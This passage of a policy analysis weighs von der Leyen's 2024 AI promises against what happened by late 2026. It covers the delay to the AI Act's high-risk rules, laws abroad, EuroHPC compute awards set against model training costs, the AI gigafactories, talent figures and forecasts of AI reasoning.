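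Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay, and large technology companies had lobbied for more time. This is some evidence against the claim that the Act would enable innovation, but it isn't conclusive. If the Act makes the public more willing to use AI, every company benefits a little, however much it spends on compliance, but each pays its own compliance costs. A company could therefore reasonably want a later deadline even if the Act were good for the industry as a whole. A company may also accept the rules but object to following them without standards.

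The delay does more to undermine von der Leyen's December 2023 argument that the Act provides legal certainty. Companies preparing for August 2026 did not know for certain until July that most of them had another 16 months. Those that were ready on time gained nothing over competitors that had waited, so companies may take the next deadline less seriously.

Critics disagree about what the EU should have done instead. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and places excessive requirements on high-risk systems. Raposo says the EU has only gained time and calls the amendment's changes "more cosmetic than real". That description fits the core requirements on risk management and data, which are largely unchanged, but it understates the changes for machinery and safety components, which will matter to manufacturers.

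Some civil society groups make the opposite complaint, that the amendment is a retreat from hard-won rights, according to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, an overview by the policy scholar Philip Haynes. Haynes also thinks the EU's priorities have shifted from managing risks and protecting rights towards removing obstacles for business.

The official reply, given in the amendment the Commission proposed, is that the change is meant to make the Act easier to apply "without reducing the level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. The delay does not abolish any of the main requirements, and a rule protects people less than it appears to if nobody can apply it properly. Data protection and anti-discrimination law still apply in the meantime.

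But the reply leaves out the Act's exemption for older systems. The high-risk rules will not cover a system already on the market when they start, unless its design later changes significantly. The amendment confirms that if a company has lawfully sold even one unit before then, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Every month of delay therefore adds systems that may never have to comply. For example, a recruitment tool launched in 2027 can stay outside the rules as long as its maker doesn't significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2030. Many companies will update their software often enough to lose the exemption, but some could put off improvements to keep it. On this point the critics are right that the postponement reduces protection, and the effect can outlast the 16-month delay.

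### Have other countries copied it?

When negotiators reached their deal in 2023, Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, said that strong EU rules could "set a powerful example for many governments considering regulation" (quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU agrees landmark artificial intelligence rules*). A few countries have since passed broad AI laws. Tan (2026), in *China's AI Regulation Shift*, cites the EU's and Vietnam's laws as examples of a single comprehensive framework.

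Among the larger economies, South Korea probably has the law most like the EU's. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, also singles out sensitive "high-impact" uses, including health care, hiring and loan decisions, and requires labels on AI-generated content. But it is much milder. It has no list of banned practices, and its highest fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), compared with €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for the worst offences in the EU. The similarities suggest European influence but do not prove it, since any government that sorts AI by risk is likely to think of hospitals and job applications. South Korea's duties for high-impact AI took effect almost two years before the EU's high-risk rules are due to start, though its government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

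China has not followed the European model. Its legislature included AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but there is still no official draft of a comprehensive law, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*. Tan describes China's continued use of separate, targeted rules as a deliberate choice that gives it more flexibility but leaves gaps and contradictions between the rules.

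The American state laws resemble a different part of the AI Act, the chapter on general-purpose models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of frontier models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours and applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

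Like the AI Act, these laws require the developers of the most capable models to assess their dangers and report what goes wrong. Unlike the Act, none of the three has a system of duties for uses such as hiring and credit, the part of the Act on which von der Leyen based her argument about trust. New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, while the 2023 agreement allowed fines of €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaching the Act's main obligations.

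## Supercomputers for start-ups: the promise and the delivery

European start-ups did get time on public supercomputers, though some of that time was on offer before the speech. It has been enough to build small and medium-sized language models, but not models that compete with the best American and Chinese ones. In 2025 the EU announced much larger sites, called AI gigafactories, to close that gap. By early December 2026 it had not chosen anyone to build them.

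### Engineers and data

Von der Leyen gave no source for her "nearly 200,000 software engineers" with AI experience. The figure very probably came from *Atlas* (2023), a guide to European technical talent by the American venture capital firm Sequoia. *Atlas* counts 195,000 such engineers and makes the same comparison with the United States and China.

But Sequoia's comparison covers a much smaller core of about 43,000 dedicated AI specialists, whose share of all software engineers was 30% higher in Europe than in the US. fDi Intelligence gives the shares as 1.4% in Europe, 1.1% in the US and 0.5% in China. Von der Leyen combined this group's lead over the US with the headcount of the larger group.

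Sequoia's "Europe" also includes Britain, Switzerland and Ukraine. London had around 20,000 of the engineers, about a tenth of the total and more than twice as many as any other European city. According to Sequoia's *Methodology*, the counts come from public LinkedIn and GitHub profiles. The comparison with China is especially doubtful because LinkedIn covers China poorly.

Europe has a high share of AI specialists, but Interface's *Talent in, Talent out* (2026) finds that the US and India have the largest AI workforces, with Germany fifth, though it leaves out China's domestic workforce for lack of data. Many of Europe's specialists also work for American companies. By Sequoia's count, Google and Amazon each employed nearly twice as many of them as any other company in the region. Interface also reports that more AI talent now moves from the US to Europe than the other way, for the first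 time in years, which favours von der Leyen's argument.

Her claim that Europe has industrial data of "unrivalled quality" is harder to check, because nobody measures the quality of a continent's data. Europe's many manufacturers plausibly hold useful records of how their machines run, which could be used to train AI to predict faults or save energy. But most of this data is held by companies that regard it as a trade secret. It is also of limited use for large language models, which learn mainly from text, and she wanted start-ups to train large models on the supercomputers.

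### Machines built for scientists

The supercomputers belong to EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and its partners buy and run them. The EU paid about half the cost of LUMI in Finland and Leonardo in Italy and gets half of their computing time. The countries that host or co-finance a machine get the rest. EuroHPC distributes the EU's share through calls for proposals, and successful applicants submit jobs to a queue. EuroHPC's 2021 rules capped commercial use at a fifth of the EU's share.

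This suits scientists, who are used to applying and waiting. A typical job is a climate simulation, which divides the atmosphere into millions of boxes and calculates how heat and air move between them. Small errors grow as the simulation runs, so it needs very precise numbers, usually 64 bits long.

Like scientific simulation, training a language model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so a scientific supercomputer can do it. But AI training can use 16-bit or shorter numbers, reads enormous amounts of text, and can run for weeks. LUMI posed another problem because its chips come from AMD, while most AI developers wrote their software for Nvidia's. A start-up can also hardly plan a product around computing time that it has to compete for and may not win.

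EuroHPC therefore needed a legal mandate to serve AI companies, machines designed for AI, and staff who could help a ten-person firm move its code to a supercomputer.

### The comparison with Microsoft

Von der Leyen's comparison with Microsoft looks reasonable based on the TOP500 list of November 2023, the supercomputer ranking current when she spoke. Microsoft's Eagle was third with 561 petaflops (one petaflop is a thousand trillion calculations per second). LUMI was fifth with 380 and Leonardo sixth with 239, so together they were slightly faster than Eagle.

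The list is a poor guide to AI computing power, though. It ranks machines by how fast they solve equations with 64-bit numbers, the kind of work simulations need. Eagle's 14,400 Nvidia H100 chips were a generation newer than Leonardo's and much faster at AI training. Eagle was also only one of Microsoft's machines, and in May 2024 the company said it was adding the equivalent of five Eagles every month.

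The comparison fails mainly because the machines are used differently. Microsoft built supercomputers for OpenAI and let it use them for long periods to train models and answer ChatGPT users. EuroHPC splits each machine among many projects, and von der Leyen offered start-ups access for developing, training and testing models. A start-up that trained a successful model on LUMI would still have to rent computers elsewhere to serve its customers.

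### What two million GPU-hours can buy

The best test of the offer is the Large AI Grand Challenge, a contest that was already under way. It opened on 16 November 2023, and its first deadline was 16 January 2024, the day of the speech, according to the European Cluster Collaboration Platform's *AI-BOOST Large AI Grand Challenge*. The organisers later accepted proposals until 13 February, as Slator's *Lingua Custodia, Unbabel, Tilde, Textgain Win EC’s Large AI Grand Challenge* reports.

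The competition drew 94 proposals, and its four winners shared €1 million and 8 million GPU-hours on the LUMI and Leonardo supercomputers, according to LUMI. A GPU-hour is one AI chip running for one hour. Multiverse Computing, a Spanish start-up that came fifth, got 800,000 hours on MareNostrum 5 in Barcelona, according to CORDIS's *Winners of prominent AI open innovation competition announced*.

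Each of the four had 2 million GPU-hours to use within a year, equal to about 230 chips running day and night. The table compares this with figures that developers of open models have published for their training runs.

| Award or model | GPU-hours | Chip |
|---|---|---|
| One Grand Challenge winner (2024) | 2 million | AMD MI250X or Nvidia A100 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 8B (2024) | 1.5 million | Nvidia H100 |
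| Meta's Llama 3.1 70B (2024) | 7 million | Nvidia H100 |
| Meta's Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 30.8 million | Nvidia H100 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 2.8 million | Nvidia H800 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (2025) | 2.1 million | Nvidia H100 |

To train its largest model, Meta used about 15 times as many GPU hours as one winner received, and almost four times as many as all four winners received together. The gap in computing power was wider still, because Meta's H100 chips are, on paper, about three times as fast at AI training calculations as the chips in LUMI and Leonardo. One award was therefore worth perhaps a fortieth of Meta's training run.

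Cineca's *Large AI Grand Challenge*, a call from the consortium that runs Leonardo, required the winners to train a model from scratch with at least 30 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), not to match Meta. The award was ample for that. An A100 can do about 3.1 × 10^14 operations per second. If a start-up achieves 40% of this rate, 2 million GPU-hours give about 9 × 10^23 operations, enough to train a 30-billion-parameter model on 5 trillion words and word fragments. That total is less than a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk.

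The newer models in the table show that developers now need less computing time to train a good model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b with roughly as many hours as one European winner received, although on faster chips. These figures leave out failed experiments and earlier research, which can use far more computing time than the final run. So an award of this size is now enough to train a rather good model, but mostly for a company that already knows how to build one.

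### From AI factories to gigafactories

On 24 January 2024, eight days after the speech, the Commission presented its AI innovation package. It proposed to change EuroHPC's rules so that EuroHPC could buy, upgrade and run supercomputers for AI and provide related services to start-ups. The Council adopted the change in June. The resulting centres, called AI factories, are computing centres that also offer advice, training and data.

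EuroHPC chose the first seven AI factories in December 2024 and awarded them about €765 million, according to the European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending. Eleven months from proposal to selection is quick by EU standards. To make room for them in its budget, the auditors found, EuroHPC had cancelled or postponed several other investments. It was also short of staff, with 14 of the 39 extra posts it should have filled by the end of 2023 still vacant a year later.

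By October 2025 EuroHPC had chosen 19 AI factories. Small firms can apply for up to 5,000 GPU-hours to try out a machine, up to 50,000 through a fast procedure, and more through a larger call. Fifty thousand hours is plenty for adapting an existing model to, say, Portuguese medical records, but at a fortieth of a Grand Challenge award, it is too little to train a large model from scratch.

Some start-ups have put public computing to good use. Mistral, the French developer, thanked Leonardo's operators for their help when it released its first model in September 2023, four months before Davos. Tilde, a Latvian winner of the Grand Challenge, released a 30-billion-parameter model for European languages in September 2025. But Mistral has since turned to private data centres, including its own, which suggests that the public machines are more useful for getting started than for growing. The number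 of companies that go on to sell something they trained on these machines would be a better measure of whether the programme works than the number of AI factories or applicants.

The largest AI factories were to have up to 25,000 advanced chips, enough for mid-sized models. At the AI summit in Paris on 11 February 2025, von der Leyen therefore announced InvestAI, a plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI, including €20 billion for gigafactories with around 100,000 chips each.

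The AI gigafactories have been slow to arrive. The EU adopted a legal framework, Regulation 2026/150, only in early 2026, and opened the call for bids on 30 July. The Commission estimates that each site needs at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026). Seven sites would thus cost around €30 billion, the figure in the headline of Haeck (2026), *EU launches €30B push to build 7 massive AI data centers*. Haeck lists Germany, Greece, Portugal, Italy and Spain as backers of the largest plans.

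Reports of the public contribution vary a lot. ABC News' *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) says the EU plans to invest €10 billion, while Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’*, puts the money committed at about €1 billion. Private investors would have to supply most of the rest. For comparison, Microsoft planned to spend about $80 billion on AI data centres in the year to June 2025.

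Part of the public support consists of buying computing time. Portugal's bid for a site at Sines, for example, comes with up to €200 million of public money to do this, which EuroHPC would match, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026). This gives an investor a guaranteed customer, but the combined €400 million would cover at most a tenth of a €4 billion site. The head of the Luso-German Chamber of Commerce said German investors were watching the project and worried about bureaucracy.

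Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reports that in October the EU moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December because it had received no bids. That is a poor sign, although companies often submit large bids on the last day and three weeks still remained. In 2025, 76 groups had expressed interest, and von der Leyen told the European Parliament that September that "the response was overwhelming". But expressing interest costs almost nothing, while a bidder has to find several billion euros and enough customers to pay it back.

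The scientific supercomputers have done better. In November 2026 Germany's JUPITER was among the world's ten most powerful, and EuroHPC expects a second machine of its class, Alice Recoque, in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). Europe can evidently build excellent supercomputers with public money, but it has more trouble building them at the scale AI companies now use. As Stan notes, the gigafactories would also still run on American chips.

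### Shared data and all EU languages

Four months after the speech, the European Court of Auditors found that EU-funded data spaces, in which organisations share data under agreed rules, had been slow to start. It also found that the measures for a single data market were too new to boost AI investment soon. The health data space, one of the most advanced, became law in 2025, but most of its rules on reusing records for research apply only from 2029.

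Von der Leyen's promise of data in all EU languages has gone somewhat better. Tilde's project concentrated on Balto-Slavic languages, which large American developers have less commercial reason to serve well. The smallest languages, such as Maltese and Irish, will probably stay the hardest to support, because a law that makes hospitals share their records can't create much new text in those languages.

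### From trust to independence

In January 2024, von der Leyen presented computing power as a way to use Europe's strengths. A year later, in *Davos 2025*, she spoke of a "sea-change in global affairs" (von der Leyen, 2025), and three weeks later in Paris she insisted that the AI race was far from over. There she still defended the AI Act as a source of trust, but added that the EU had to cut red tape. Months later, the Commission proposed delaying the Act's high-risk rules.

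By her State of the Union address in September 2025, von der Leyen's main reason for investing had become political. She called European AI "essential for our future independence", and independence was also the theme of her Davos speech in January 2026. This is a stronger argument for public spending than the one she made in 2024, because a government may reasonably pay extra for a supply that nobody else can cut off. But independence is also harder to achieve. Renting time on American chips in a European building would meet a start-up's needs, but it would make Europe only partly independent.

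Her expectations of AI had also grown. In May 2025 she told a conference on the EU budget that people had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but that "we expect this to happen already next year". That November, dozens of scientists asked her in an open letter to retract the remark, arguing that it was based on AI companies' marketing rather than on science. The Commission had cited the companies' chief executives as sources.

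The forecast has held up well. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. By July a counterexample found with the AI model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, is false in three or more dimensions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that the counterexample is very quick to check but that brute force would hardly have found it. AI's abilities remain uneven. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. But "approach human reasoning" is a fair description of systems that can solve such mathematical problems and complete such research tasks. Although the people selling the product were roughly right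 in this case, the scientists were right that a Commission president should have better evidence than sellers' predictions.
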